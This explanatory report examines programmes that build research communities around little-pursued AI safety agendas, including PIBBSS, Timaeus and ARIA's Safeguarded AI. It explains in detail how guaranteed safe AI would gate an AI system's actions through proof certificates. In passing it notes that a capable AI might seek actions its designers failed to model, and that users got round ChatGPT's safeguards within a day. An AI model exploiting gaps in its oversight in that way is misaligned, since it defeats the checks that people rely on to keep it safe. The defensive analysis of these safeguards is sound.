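# Building a research community around an unpopular AI safety agenda through a dedicated programme

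## What a seeding programme is, and the cases examined

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as their developers and users intend, including in situations that nobody could test beforehand. It is one part of AI safety, which also covers misuse, security and regulation. Alignment researchers work on different agendas. An agenda is a research direction with its own central questions, methods and account of how it would make AI safer. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, such as having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a judge. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained network. Agent foundations is more abstract, and its researchers study, mostly with mathematics, what it means for anything to have goals and make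 decisions.

Some AI safety agendas have teams at the large AI companies, while others have had a handful of people scattered across universities and small charities. Since 2021, several organisers have used government and philanthropic money to try to build research communities around agendas that few researchers would have chosen on their own.

### Why effort gathers on a few agendas

A researcher who wants to earn a living from alignment work has to go where the jobs are, and many are at AI companies. The founders of Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026 with an emphasis on theory, wrote that most safety research at the companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely experimental. They added that even someone who joins a company with the promise of pursuing a different approach may find it hard to escape the pull of urgent work. Their account is informed,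 but they gave no headcount to support it, and they were recruiting and raising money for an alternative when they wrote it.

Mentors narrow the choice further. Ryan Kidd (2024) wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that MATS, the training programme he helps to run, selects newcomers to fit what its established mentors want, not for their own research ideas. Its main phase lasts ten weeks, but Kidd thought that people who can open up a new research direction need twelve to twenty-four months of development, and he saw little demand for them on the job market. His account is more credible because he was describing a weakness of his own programme. An agenda with few senior researchers can offer few mentors, so few newcomers join it, and some years later it still has few senior researchers.

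Universities also influence what researchers work on, because academic careers reward papers. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings scholars from other disciplines into alignment, first ran in 2022. Its organisers later suspected that academic incentives had pushed fellows towards paper-like work and away from quicker write-ups that others could criticise. They also warned that a fellow's outside career can affect their choice of topic. An agenda with no established venues or standard tests is a poor career choice for someone whose next post depends on publications.

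Funders' preferences are another factor. Kidd observed in 2024 that the main funders of technical safety work had moved towards applied research, and he worried that PIBBSS might turn to mainstream interpretability to get funding. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation, made its largest technical safety grant so far, committing $160 million to Resolution, as Pirate Wires reported in *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Theoretical work now has a wealthy funder, though a particular theory may still lack one.

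### Unpopular and undervalued

An agenda is unpopular if few researchers work on it, whatever the reason. It is undervalued if an extra researcher would do more good working on it than on what they would otherwise do. People who promote small agendas often assume that an unpopular agenda is also undervalued. Researchers may stay away because there is too little money, training, mentorship or jobs, but they may also stay away because many able people have examined the idea and concluded that it will not work.

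When choosing causes, Coefficient Giving (2025) separately considers how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply (importance), how much philanthropic money it already attracts (neglectedness), and how much further progress funding could buy (tractability). It counts neglectedness in a cause's favour only if all else is equal. The same reasoning applies to research agendas. One more researcher increases the effort on an agenda by a tenth if it already has ten researchers, but by only a thousandth if it has a thousand. The larger increase still has no value if the agenda cannot succeed.

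Kidd made a careful case for backing an unpopular agenda when he gave $25,000 to PIBBSS. In the post explaining the grant, he said he thought MATS's mixture of basic and applied work was the better overall strategy. But he argued that other institutions neglected PIBBSS's kind of speculative research, and that some of it might matter a great deal if the more popular approaches failed. Someone could accept all of that and still turn down a particular project. It also follows that an organiser can recruit many people to an agenda and still waste their time, so the growth of a community is weak evidence that its agenda was a good one.

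### What counts as a seeding programme

A seeding programme is a planned, funded effort, run by named organisers, to create a community of researchers working on a chosen agenda. It may include grants, prizes and courses, but its organisers have different responsibilities from those of people who run any one of these alone.

A single grant pays one person or team for a piece of work. A prize pays for a finished result, so it mostly attracts people who already have the skills and can risk working unpaid. A general training course introduces newcomers to a whole field and leaves them to choose what to work on. The month-long Intensive that Iliad announced for 2026 in *Announcing* is close to this type because it covers the theory of reinforcement learning, interpretability, agent foundations, debate and more, for people with strong mathematics.

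A seeding programme differs from an ordinary grant scheme in what counts as failure. Suppose that twenty researchers each take a grant, write a good report and go back to their old subjects. This would be a success for a grant scheme but a failure for a seeding programme, because nobody is left to carry on the agenda.

### The cases

**PIBBSS.** Nora Ammann and a colleague who goes by TJ started the fellowship in the winter of 2021–22. The name stands for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, and the agenda is to study intelligent behaviour in nature and society for lessons about AI. The Long-Term Future Fund gave PIBBSS a grant for its first summer, and Open Philanthropy gave $239,000 in March 2023. In *Retrospective*, their review of the 2023 fellowship, Ammann and Dušan Nešić wrote that they knew of no other programme that specifically offered people from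 fields that study natural and social systems a way into technical safety research. The parent organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship keeps the old name.

ARIA's **Safeguarded AI** programme has £59 million in UK public funding. David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer, designed it around guaranteed safe AI. Researchers on that agenda seek numerical safety guarantees from three components: a mathematical model of the part of the world an AI system acts in, a specification of what counts as safe there, and a verifier that checks the system's output against both. When the first call for proposals opened in April 2024, Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) described the research effort on such guarantees so far as very small. ARIA has since narrowed the programme to verification tools and cybersecurity.

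Jesse Hoogland and colleagues launched **Timaeus**, a small research organisation, in October 2023 with $142,000 raised through the funding website Manifund. Its agenda is based on singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics founded by Sumio Watanabe that relates the geometry of a model's possible settings to how the model learns. Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, set out how to apply the theory to alignment.

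**Iliad** recruits from mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. Its 2026 Intensive and three-month research fellowship in London grew out of a pilot residency it ran with PIBBSS. It runs the fellowship with PrincInt. Iliad supports mathematical alignment research in general, so it is mainly a comparison for the narrower programmes.

Researchers from Timaeus and from the Alignment Team of the UK's AI Security Institute founded **Resolution** in June 2026, first under the name Sequent. They want 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, working on several theoretical agendas at once. Resolution does not fit the definition of a seeding programme well, since its founders do not plan to train people early in their careers. It matters because members of a community that others seeded might find permanent posts there.

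These cases share people as well as ideas. Ammann helped run Safeguarded AI from before its start and has now succeeded Dalrymple as its director. Agustín Martínez Suñé, Safeguarded AI's science and technology lead, worked on measurable safety guarantees as a PIBBSS fellow, according to PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on its 2024 cohort. Dalrymple advised Timaeus, and Kidd put money into both Timaeus and PIBBSS. The five cases are therefore not fully independent, and a success in one may owe something to a small network of people who already knew and trusted each other, which an organiser elsewhere could not copy.

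### Who pays

Taxpayers fund the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. ARIA's first five-year budget was £800 million, according to *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* in Times Higher Education. The department plans to raise the agency's yearly allocation from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30. Safeguarded AI is a modest part of ARIA's spending, though it is very large by the standards of alignment theory.

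Coefficient Giving was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The foundation has no staff, and the couple have given away more than $5 billion through it, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Other donors provide a growing share. Coefficient Giving directed over $100 million from them in 2024 and more than twice that in roughly the first ten months of 2025. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* lists three April 2025 grants totalling $1,686,290, seven times the 2023 sum.

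Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, provides most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. The fund expected to distribute $20–40 million in 2026, some of it for climate and animal welfare, on the advice of evaluators it calls recommenders. Independent researchers can apply only with a sponsoring organisation.

The Long-Term Future Fund filled part of that gap. It pooled donations and made small grants, many of them to individuals. EA Funds, which housed it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million in total, or a little over $40,000 each on average. In August 2026 its managers announced in *Closing the LTFF* that they were stepping back and would spend the remaining balance. They will direct up to three-quarters of it themselves, mainly through a new joint funding round called Lightcone Commons, and the rest will seed a successor, the Transformative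 AI Fund. Manifund works at a similar scale. Projects post funding requests publicly on its platform, and private donors fund them either directly or through "regrantors", who choose what to support with a budget a donor has entrusted to them.

The five private funders on this list draw on fewer than five separate fortunes. Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and both he and Moskovitz are funders in the first Lightcone Commons round. EA Funds expects a great deal of new money from people who have grown rich through AI, and argues that the shortage will soon be of organisations able to use it. Most of that money has yet to arrive, and EA Funds is itself asking for donations to start such organisations.

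### Timeline, 2021 to December 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Winter 2021–22 | PIBBSS invites applications for its first fellowship |
| Summer 2022 | PIBBSS hosts 20 fellows and 14 mentors for twelve weeks |
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy makes its first listed grant to the fellowship, $239,000 |
| June–September 2023 | Second PIBBSS fellowship, with 18 fellows and 11 mentors, as Ammann and Nešić record |
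| October 2023 | Timaeus launches with $142,000 |
| January 2024 | PIBBSS begins to host full-time research affiliates |
| April–May 2024 | ARIA holds its first Safeguarded AI call, with up to £3.5 million for 10 to 16 awards, as Innovate UK Business Connect announced |
| Summer 2024 | Third PIBBSS fellowship; afterwards PIBBSS waits for confirmed funding before it opens the next |
| April 2025 | Open Philanthropy recommends $1,686,290 for the fellowship |
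| Late 2025 | ARIA turns away from its original plan for specialised AI systems and expands the work on tools |
| November 2025 | Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving |
| April–August 2026 | Dates set by Iliad for three Intensives and a research fellowship in London |
| May 2026 | ARIA publishes a revised plan centred on tools and cybersecurity |
| June 2026 | Resolution launches |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving commits $160 million to Resolution |
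| August 2026 | The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund announce its closure |
| November 2026 | Scheduled start of the first PIBBSS winter fellowship, in Cape Town, which runs to February 2027 |

### Three decisions for an organiser

The programmes differ in whom they try to recruit. PIBBSS targets doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from other fields and has more than 73 alumni. Iliad looks for mathematical ability, and Resolution for people who already need little mentoring. The alumni count measures only participation. Conversion is a researcher's lasting move from other work to the agenda, and retention is the share of participants still working on it a stated time after their programme ends.

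The founding funder is the body whose money starts a community and pays most of its early costs. An organisation's runway is the number of months it can operate on the money it holds or has been firmly promised. Resolution's commitment is more than a thousand times the sum Timaeus started with, but it paid for an institution with several research divisions, while Timaeus's money paid for a small remote team.

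Organisers must also decide how long to continue. A PIBBSS fellowship lasts about three months, while PrincInt has offered two-year research posts at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto. If a grant or programme ends with no replacement ready, the community faces a funding cliff, a sharp fall in income. The danger is greatest under single-funder dependence, where most of the work would end if one funder withdrew. Organisers who look for other money may see drift, a gradual move towards better-funded or more popular topics, which Kidd feared for PIBBSS. A community is self-sustaining once it can replace the researchers who leave and pay for its work without the founding funder. The AI safety cases only partly show how many years that takes, since the oldest took in its first fellows in June 2022.

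## Finding out why researchers avoid an agenda

Before spending anything, an organiser needs to know why so few researchers work on the agenda. Researchers may think it cannot work or will not produce anything in time to matter. They may also find it promising but lack a salary, a mentor, a place to publish or a job to go to afterwards. A programme can use money and effort to fix most of these practical problems, but it can do much less to change the two beliefs. An organiser who mistakes a belief for a practical problem will pay researchers to do work they expect to fail.

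### How to tell the causes apart

A cheap first check is to ask twenty or thirty people whose skills fit the agenda, including some who tried it and left, whether they would work on it for two years at their present salary. Someone who refuses and can name the step they expect to fail doesn't believe in the agenda, while someone who asks what happens in the third year is worried about jobs. Answers to a hypothetical question may not match what people would do, so a small, funded call for proposals is a better test if the organiser can afford one.

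Sometimes the disbelief is already documented. On its 2025 page for Safeguarded AI, ARIA wrote that so few researchers work on quantitative safety guarantees because "they're considered impossible or impractical". A programme can answer disbelief only with results, preferably ones that the doubters said in advance would convince them. In a comment on *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Nora Ammann wrote that she had seen many theoretical ideas that seemed compelling but led to nothing useful, because the people pursuing them had no experiments to guide them. She wanted PIBBSS to take ideas from levels one to three of a readiness scale to levels five to seven, where they have some initial evidence. A programme can fund that work, though the evidence may support the doubters.

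To find out whether timing is a concern, the organiser can ask when the agenda might produce something an AI developer could use, and when the systems it is meant for will exist. If most informed people expect the systems to arrive well before the usable results, adding researchers will help only if they can greatly speed up the work.

A shortage of money is easier to spot, because funders have turned down good proposals or people are working on the agenda unpaid. The shortage may arise because donors lack qualified people to judge proposals. Kidd admitted in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that he did not really know how to evaluate speculative basic research and would rather defer to experts. An organiser who recruits trusted evaluators may therefore bring in money that donors were holding back.

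For mentorship, it helps to ask the agenda's senior researchers how many capable newcomers they turned away last year. If nobody applied, a lack of mentors is probably not the main obstacle. Other missing resources can also stop willing people. In medicine, according to RoRI's *Why researchers change direction*, scientists may find it harder to move to or from work on diseases common in low-income countries, partly because of problems with research capacity and the supply of reagents. (RoRI is the Research on Research Institute, based in London.)

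The organiser can check whether the agenda lacks a venue by looking at where its existing papers appeared and why journals rejected others. Clem, a commenter who led the 2024 PIBBSS fellowship, thought the field lacked a venue devoted mainly to basic research of this kind. A programme can start a workshop or journal fairly cheaply. Jobs are harder to provide because a programme can pay salaries only while it lasts, and universities and companies decide whether to hire people afterwards. The organiser should ask them whether they would hire these researchers before recruiting anyone.

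### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how readily scientists change topics in response to funding, using records from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. In the NIH's open competitions, scientists can propose almost any topic within the agency's mission. The NIH also issues Requests for Applications, which set aside money for topics it has chosen. NIH staff told Myers that they use these requests to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. This makes the requests fairly similar to an attempt to start research on an unpopular agenda.

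A scientist who answers one of these calls could instead have entered an open competition with a familiar topic, so the extra money needed to attract an application puts a price on changing direction. Myers measured how similar each scientist's earlier papers were to each call, using an algorithm that compares their wording and gives more weight to rare terms. His data covered about 140,000 potential applicants and more than 20 million scientist-call pairs, of which roughly one in 1,800 resulted in an application.

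In simplified form, his model was:

chance of applying = α + σ × similarity + φ × money on offer + δ × expected rivals + other factors

The Greek letters σ, φ and δ stand for how much the chance changes with each item. Dividing φ by σ gives the loss of similarity that an extra dollar makes up for. A generous call also attracts more applicants, and the prospect of competing with them puts scientists off, so the estimate understates the money's appeal. To correct for this, Myers predicted every scientist's chance of applying from similarity, money and other features of the call, then added up the predictions for everyone else to get the number of rivals each scientist would expect. He then estimated the model again with that number included. In one version, with the variables measured in standard deviations (a common unit of spread), similarity had 6.8 times the effect of money before this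 correction and 4.3 times after it.

In his lecture slides *The Economics of Science*, Myers (2024) estimated that funding has to rise by about 10% to move a scientist to a topic 1% less similar to their earlier work, an elasticity of about 0.1. The abstract of his draft, in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the funding needed to move someone by one standard deviation as four times the usual amount, or an extra $1 million a year. The two figures roughly agree, because fourfold funding is a 300% increase, which at an elasticity of 0.1 produces a change of about 30%. In *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, Dinerstein (2019) illustrated a change of that size with a researcher who moves from a vaccine for one virus to a vaccine for another, using the same animal and approach.

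Scientists who already worked very close to a call's topic were far more likely to apply. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being in the top percentile for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may have more than made up for the extra cost.

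His estimates are useful for choosing whom to approach, but the $1 million figure is a poor basis for an AI safety organiser's budget. It describes established biomedical scientists, who often use individual pieces of equipment costing over $100,000. Moving to alignment theory should be cheaper for a mathematician, who mainly needs time, and for a doctoral student, who has less specialised knowledge to leave behind. But a move from ecology to AI alignment is far larger than a move from one virus to another, and the NIH data don't show that the cost rises linearly with the size of the move.

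Myers's price also combines several causes that an organiser needs to separate. Equipment, habit, taste and doubt about the topic all reduce applications, and in the model they all appear as a need for more money. If the obstacle is that nobody can supervise a newcomer, a larger grant may achieve little. Small awards are unlikely to attract senior researchers in any case. The Good Science Project, which argues for large "field-shift" grants, considers an existing NIH award of $40,000 too small to tempt established scientists, who often hold million-dollar portfolios.

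### Whether redirected scientists stay

A seeding programme depends on researchers continuing with the agenda after the grant ends, so an organiser also needs to know whether they do. Dinerstein summarised Myers's draft as saying that many scientists returned to their main interests. In his 2024 slides, Myers answers the question of whether the changes persist with an unqualified "yes". His later account deserves more weight than a summary of the draft, but other researchers have found less lasting effects.

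In *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?*, Madsen and Nielsen studied 10,475 British researchers in physics, engineering and bioscience. They compared recipients of thematic grants, where the funder sets the aims, with similar recipients of grants for their own ideas. Those with thematic grants changed their interests slightly more, but both groups tended to return to their earlier interests when the funding ended. According to Science Business' *Study casts doubt on whether grants for specific fields can enduringly reshape what researchers work on*, RoRI studied targeted grants in Norway and Switzerland and similarly concluded that they do not change what scientists study in the longer term.

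The design of a funding call seems to affect how far researchers move towards its topic. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared funded US scientists with similar scientists who had no such grant. The funded scientists' later papers moved closer to the grant's topic. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy research agency that deliberately seeks people new to clean energy, and smaller for general calls. This is encouraging for an organiser who plans to recruit outsiders, though a shift towards a topic after a grant falls short of a lasting change of field.

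Mancuso and Broström (2026), in *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?*, found that applicants to targeted calls in Sweden moved towards the topic more than comparable scientists who did not apply. But rejected applicants moved about as much as winners, so the money itself may have done little. Writing a proposal may draw people into a subject, or the applicants may already have been heading there, and Mancuso and Broström do not claim to have separated the two. Either way, everyone who applies to a small call, including those rejected, is worth talking to. An organiser who counts only the winners' later papers will also give the grant credit for changes that would have happened without it.

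Redirecting researchers can also lower the quality of their work. *Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026), a study of which teams publish influential papers, warns that shifts away from familiar areas could produce less impactful research. It favours giving resources to researchers already working on the topic. An agenda with ten researchers soon runs out of such people, and the organiser then has to look to those whose present work is closest.

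### When researchers have good reasons to stay away

If nobody works on an agenda because capable people tried it and left, a seeding programme pays researchers to take up work that others had good reason to abandon. It may also attract the people with the fewest other options. Myers found that productive scientists pursued targeted NIH grants, which is some reassurance, but they already knew the funder and the topics were close to their own.

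A lack of researchers is only weak evidence that an agenda is flawed. Most researchers have never examined most agendas, and some stay out because of the people already there. The appendix to Myers describes earlier work by Pierre Azoulay and colleagues showing that when scientists die prematurely, researchers from neighbouring fields move into their area. Those newcomers had presumably thought the subject worth studying all along. The best people to ask are those who tried the agenda and gave it up. The organiser should take a flaw very seriously if several of them name it independently, but the agenda may be sound if they say they left because of contracts, supervisors or the next job.

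### The case against guaranteed safe AI

Guaranteed safe AI is a good test case because its own funder acknowledged the disbelief in it. The main criticism is that a correct proof can show that an AI system stays within a safety specification inside a mathematical model, but the system can still cause harm in the world if the model leaves something out. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety, that the most worrying threats involve physical and biological systems too complex to model in enough detail. He also argued that even with a good model, people would struggle to collect the data about starting conditions that a strong guarantee needs.

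Proponents accept part of this. Towards Guaranteed Safe AI, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, defined the guarantee as relative to the world model, so it can be no better than the model. ARIA also limited the setting to specialised systems for high-risk uses. Dalrymple planned to use general-purpose AI to build these systems, and to give them the kind of guarantees people expect in nuclear power and passenger aviation. AI would help experts in each domain write the world models, and people would review the models and inspect samples of the behaviour they predict.

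The comparison with aviation only partly supports the proponents' case. Engineers estimate the risk of failure without a perfect model of the atmosphere, but they have decades of accident records to correct their models. A capable AI system, unlike an aircraft, might also look for actions that its designers forgot to model. The reply works best for a narrow system in a well-measured setting, but nobody has a convincing model of how a general-purpose assistant affects the millions of people who talk to it.

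The criticism is strong against the broad ambition but leaves the narrow one open. A programme can test the narrow one by building a model of one system, obtaining the guarantee and counting how often events fall outside the model. ARIA has since moved towards verification tools and cybersecurity, where much of what a model has to describe is itself software. Because so few people had tried the approach when the programme began, the doubters were mostly predicting failure rather than speaking from experience. Their predictions deserve less weight than reports from people who tried, although researchers can sometimes recognise an impossible project without attempting it.

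### Insurance against a bad scenario

Kidd argued for "blue sky" (speculative basic) research as insurance in case more popular approaches fail. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he wrote that they could fail if early AI systems turn out to be poor assistants for alignment research, or if AI improves itself very rapidly in an "intelligence explosion". He also mentioned a benign scenario in which artificial general intelligence takes longer to arrive, giving slow research time to produce results.

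A commenter called James doubted that anyone would use the results. Prominent approaches to alignment rely on a slow takeoff, a gradual rise in AI capabilities, because it makes the problem much easier. He expected developers to press ahead with those easier methods even if good theoretical work existed. If progress is gradual, the easier methods are probably enough and the theoretical work goes unused. If it is sudden, developers will have relied on the wrong methods and it will be too late.

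The disagreement is easier to see if the value of the insurance is written as a product:

chance of the bad scenario × chance that the research succeeds × chance that developers use it × benefit if they do

Suppose the bad scenario has a 20% chance of happening, the research has a 10% chance of succeeding, and developers have a 50% chance of using it if it succeeds. The research then has a 1% chance of helping. If the chance that developers would use it is only 5%, the overall chance falls to 0.1%. James could therefore accept Kidd's first two numbers and still reject the investment.

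He allowed two exceptions. Researchers might find a way to detect a fast takeoff early, with evidence strong enough to make developers pause or drop their plans, or they might find a method so good that developers would prefer it even under gradual progress. He thought both unlikely, but added that this did not make the work bad. Clem replied to Kidd that a better understanding of agency and learning would help in many scenarios and probably inform ordinary alignment work soon. That may be true, but it no longer justifies the research as insurance, so the research has to compete with other work that should be useful soon.

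James's objection does not apply to Kidd's case of a longer wait for general AI, but it identifies a cause of unpopularity that fellowships and mentors cannot remove, because the obstacle is what developers would do with a good result. An organiser can investigate this by asking safety teams at AI companies which findings would make them change their plans. Vague encouragement should count for little, but if a team names a result and describes how it would use it, the programme can work towards that result.

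After these interviews, an organiser can match each cause to a remedy and decide whether to go ahead.

| Cause | Remedy | Sign that no programme will help |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers think the agenda cannot work | Pay for a small test that doubters agree would change their minds | People who tried the agenda name the same basic flaw, and no affordable test could prove them wrong |
| Researchers think it will come too late | Aim first for partial results that developers can use early | No developer can name a result that would change its plans |
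| No money | Offer grants, and recruit evaluators who know the subject | Qualified people turn down fully paid posts |
| No mentors or way in | Pay senior researchers to teach, and write introductory material | Nobody competent will supervise, even when paid |
| No place to publish | Start a workshop or journal with some outside reviewers | Only the agenda's own researchers will read or review the work |
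| No later job | Get commitments from employers before recruiting | Employers would not hire even the most successful participants |

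## Commissioning the research by contract: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

When ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, it knew that most researchers considered this kind of guarantee impossible or impractical. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, divided the agenda into separate pieces of work, and ARIA offered to pay established researchers and companies to do them. A mathematician could accept the money without leaving a university post or believing the whole plan would succeed. ARIA did not try to win over the sceptics first, and its plan included no fellowship or course for newcomers.

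### How guaranteed safe AI would work

AI companies judge safety mainly by testing. They ask a model questions or have skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour, and release it if it behaves well enough. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) objected that tests can reveal faults but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted developers of dangerous systems to prove limits on what those systems can do, using a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

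An invented example shows how the parts work together. An AI system runs a town's battery and decides each minute how much of its electricity to sell. The local hospital relies on the same battery in emergencies.

The world model describes what can happen. The town uses between 0 and 3 units of electricity a minute, a sale removes whatever amount the AI system chooses, and a standby generator can add 5 units a minute. The engineers have no reliable probabilities for the town's use, so the model allows any value in the range. Researchers call this Knightian uncertainty. A world model also has to handle Bayesian uncertainty, where the possible values have probabilities.

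The safety specification is that the battery must always hold at least 10 units. A system can satisfy this specification completely and then has nothing more to gain from it, unlike with the rewards that developers often train AI systems to maximise. Specifications can also contain probabilities. ARIA gave the example of an upper limit on the chance that a controller harms someone who would have been unhurt if the controller had done nothing.

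Suppose the battery holds 20 units and the AI system wants to sell 5. In the worst case 20 − 5 − 3 = 12 units remain, so the sale is safe. A sale of 9 could leave only 8 units. A proof certificate is a record of this kind of reasoning, written so that a simple program can check it.

The gatekeeper stands between the AI system and the battery, and allows a sale only if it has a valid certificate. Otherwise it switches to a backup policy, a cautious rule that is easier to prove safe. Here the backup policy is to sell nothing and run the generator. The battery then gains at least 2 units, because the generator adds 5 and the town uses at most 3. So whatever the AI system proposes, a minute that starts with at least 10 units also ends with at least 10. This holds for every later minute too, and doesn't depend on anyone understanding how the AI system makes its decisions.

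The proof is far harder to find for a real grid. ARIA noted in 2026 that engineers needed about 27 person-years to verify seL4, the 9,300-line core of an operating system. That is roughly 340 lines per person per year. Dalrymple's plan was to have frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, search for the proofs and have a small, separately verified program check them. An unreliable AI system could waste time, but it could not get a false proof accepted unless the checker had a fault. Developers would also adapt a frontier model into a controller that is easier to verify.

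A correct proof still depends on the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues gave a formula for a simple kind of error. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Suppose the town has a 1 in 100,000 chance of using more than 3 units in any given minute. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 99.94% for one hour, but only about 0.5% for a year of 525,600 minutes. The battery might well operate safely all year, but the proof gives almost no reason to expect it. ARIA planned to require guarantees only over limited periods, and to add monitoring that would warn operators when events departed from the model.

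Dalrymple and colleagues ranked world models by how much safety they would provide. Level 0 means no model, and level 1 is a simulator trained on data that works in a way nobody can inspect. Level 3 models describe cause and effect, and human experts have fully audited them. A level 4 model is proven to be faithful to the laws of physics. ARIA aimed for levels 2 to 4. Safety specifications have a similar scale, from no specification at level 0 to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every situation. The battery rule is at level 3 on this scale because it is handwritten and covers one limited property.

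People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested modelling them like the town in the example, by allowing a range of possible behaviour and proving safety for all of it. But the wider the range, the less the gatekeeper can approve. If the town could use 12 units a minute, even selling nothing and running the generator would not protect the hospital's reserve.

They also answered the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argued that an AI system that could reliably carry out a complicated and dangerous plan would have to predict the world well, so good models must be possible. This is only partly convincing, because the system would have to predict the results of one plan, while a guarantee has to cover everything the system might do. Their stronger reply is that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them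 explicit.

ARIA avoided some of the difficulty by seeking applications with settled science, good measurements and little sensitivity to starting conditions, where the main challenge was the number of components. Electricity grids fit that description far better than chatbot conversations do.

### How ARIA runs a programme

ARIA borrowed its method from ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, where ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, once worked. ARIA appoints each programme director for a fixed term, typically three years with a possible two-year extension, according to its *Term-limited by design* (2026). The director chooses a goal, funds people to pursue it, stops projects that are not working and puts more money into promising ones. ARIA argues that the fixed term makes directors bolder and more decisive.

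Before funding anyone, the director publishes a thesis explaining the goal and the plan, and invites criticism. Dalrymple published his in February 2024 and revised it after comments. He moved the applications call up to second so that the needs of future users could influence the tools. He also loosened the definition of a guarantee, which had required firm upper limits on risk, to include some estimates that become correct only as a computer does more work. This made the goal easier to reach, but a user may not know how much computation is enough.

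The thesis divided the programme into three technical areas, and Dalrymple designed each to answer a particular doubt:

- Many people thought that nobody could define safety in the real world mathematically. Researchers in the first area would build a language and software with which experts could do so.
- Others doubted that a provably safe system could compete with an ordinary one. The machine learning area would train a controller, tested in simulation, that was both safer and better than existing ones.
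- The last doubt was that nobody would use such systems. Teams in the applications area would get an organisation to run one in practice.

This is close to the remedy for disbelief described earlier, a test that the doubters agree would change their minds. But Dalrymple wrote down the doubts himself, and the thesis does not name any critics who accepted these demonstrations as a fair test.

He was most concerned with what governments and AI companies believed. In a simplified model of their competition, using illustrative figures, he supposed that they expected the approach to need 30 more years of research and to yield 3% of the profit of unconstrained AI. If a successful programme could change those expectations to 13 years and 6%, cooperating on safer AI would become a rational choice.

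After the thesis, ARIA issues open calls for proposals. According to the government procurement site Find a Tender, ARIA planned to fund the theory work through both contracts and grants, so "contract" describes the relationship better than the legal form. Recipients, whom ARIA calls Creators, agree that the director can redirect their work. Theory researchers began with one or two projects each, but ARIA expected that they might switch problems every quarter or even every month. It planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's results. The software teams faced a go/no-go decision after twelve months, when ARIA could end their funding.

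Dalrymple led the programme for almost three years and then handed over to Ammann, whom ARIA named as programme director in its revised thesis of May 2026. It is less clear who directs it now. After ARIA announced its eight cybersecurity projects in 2026, its programme page still had an older announcement of Ammann's appointment, but the team list there had Dalrymple as technical advisor, Martínez Suñé as science and technology lead, and nobody as programme director. Ammann may have left, or ARIA may list its directors elsewhere, since it introduces the people on the list as the team that supports the directors.

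### How ARIA planned to divide £59 million

ARIA (2025) offered the programme's largest award, £18 million or almost a third of its budget, to one non-profit that would carry out all the machine learning research. It first paid a handful of teams, each with one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would need excellent computer security and a board whose only duty was to make sure that the benefits of releasing its work far exceeded the risks. Dalrymple had wondered in the thesis whether strong enough candidates would come forward in the UK. ARIA cancelled the award when it changed the plan in late 2025.

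Even if ARIA had made the award, it might have done little to build an open research community. Dalrymple thought successful methods could also help people misuse AI, so he wanted the institution to keep most of its concrete ideas secret. The theory and software teams, by contrast, had to publish openly and release their code, while the application teams could keep what they made as commercial property.

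ARIA offered £5.4 million for a first phase of applications and planned £8.4 million for a second, which it later dropped. It wanted about ten teams of product developers and organisations that might use the products. The teams would start by finding out what users needed and drafting models by hand, because the software did not exist yet.

In February 2025, Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* announced £14.2 million for the software, a platform that would store world models, check proofs and help people work with AI assistants. ARIA wanted software companies with strong mathematical or design skills, and expected some of them to hire staff after winning an award. Another call, for £3.4 million, funded what ARIA calls sociotechnical integration, which is research on who should decide what counts as safe and how. Innovate UK Business Connect gave this research up to 18 months.

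These calls, together with up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory, come to £52.9 million. The other £6.1 million presumably had to cover later years of theory, the short machine learning awards and anything unexpected.

### The awards

| Work | Money | Projects | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory, call of April 2024 | Up to £3.5m for the first year | 22 | About £159,000 for the first year |
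| Sociotechnical integration | £3.4m for up to 18 months | 6 | About £567,000 |
| Applications, first phase, announced April 2025 | £5.4m | 9 | £600,000 |
| Platform, call of February 2025 | £14.2m for 27 or 30 months | 3 to 6 expected | £2.4m to £4.7m |
| Machine learning, call of 2025 | £18m | 1 planned, then cancelled | £18m |
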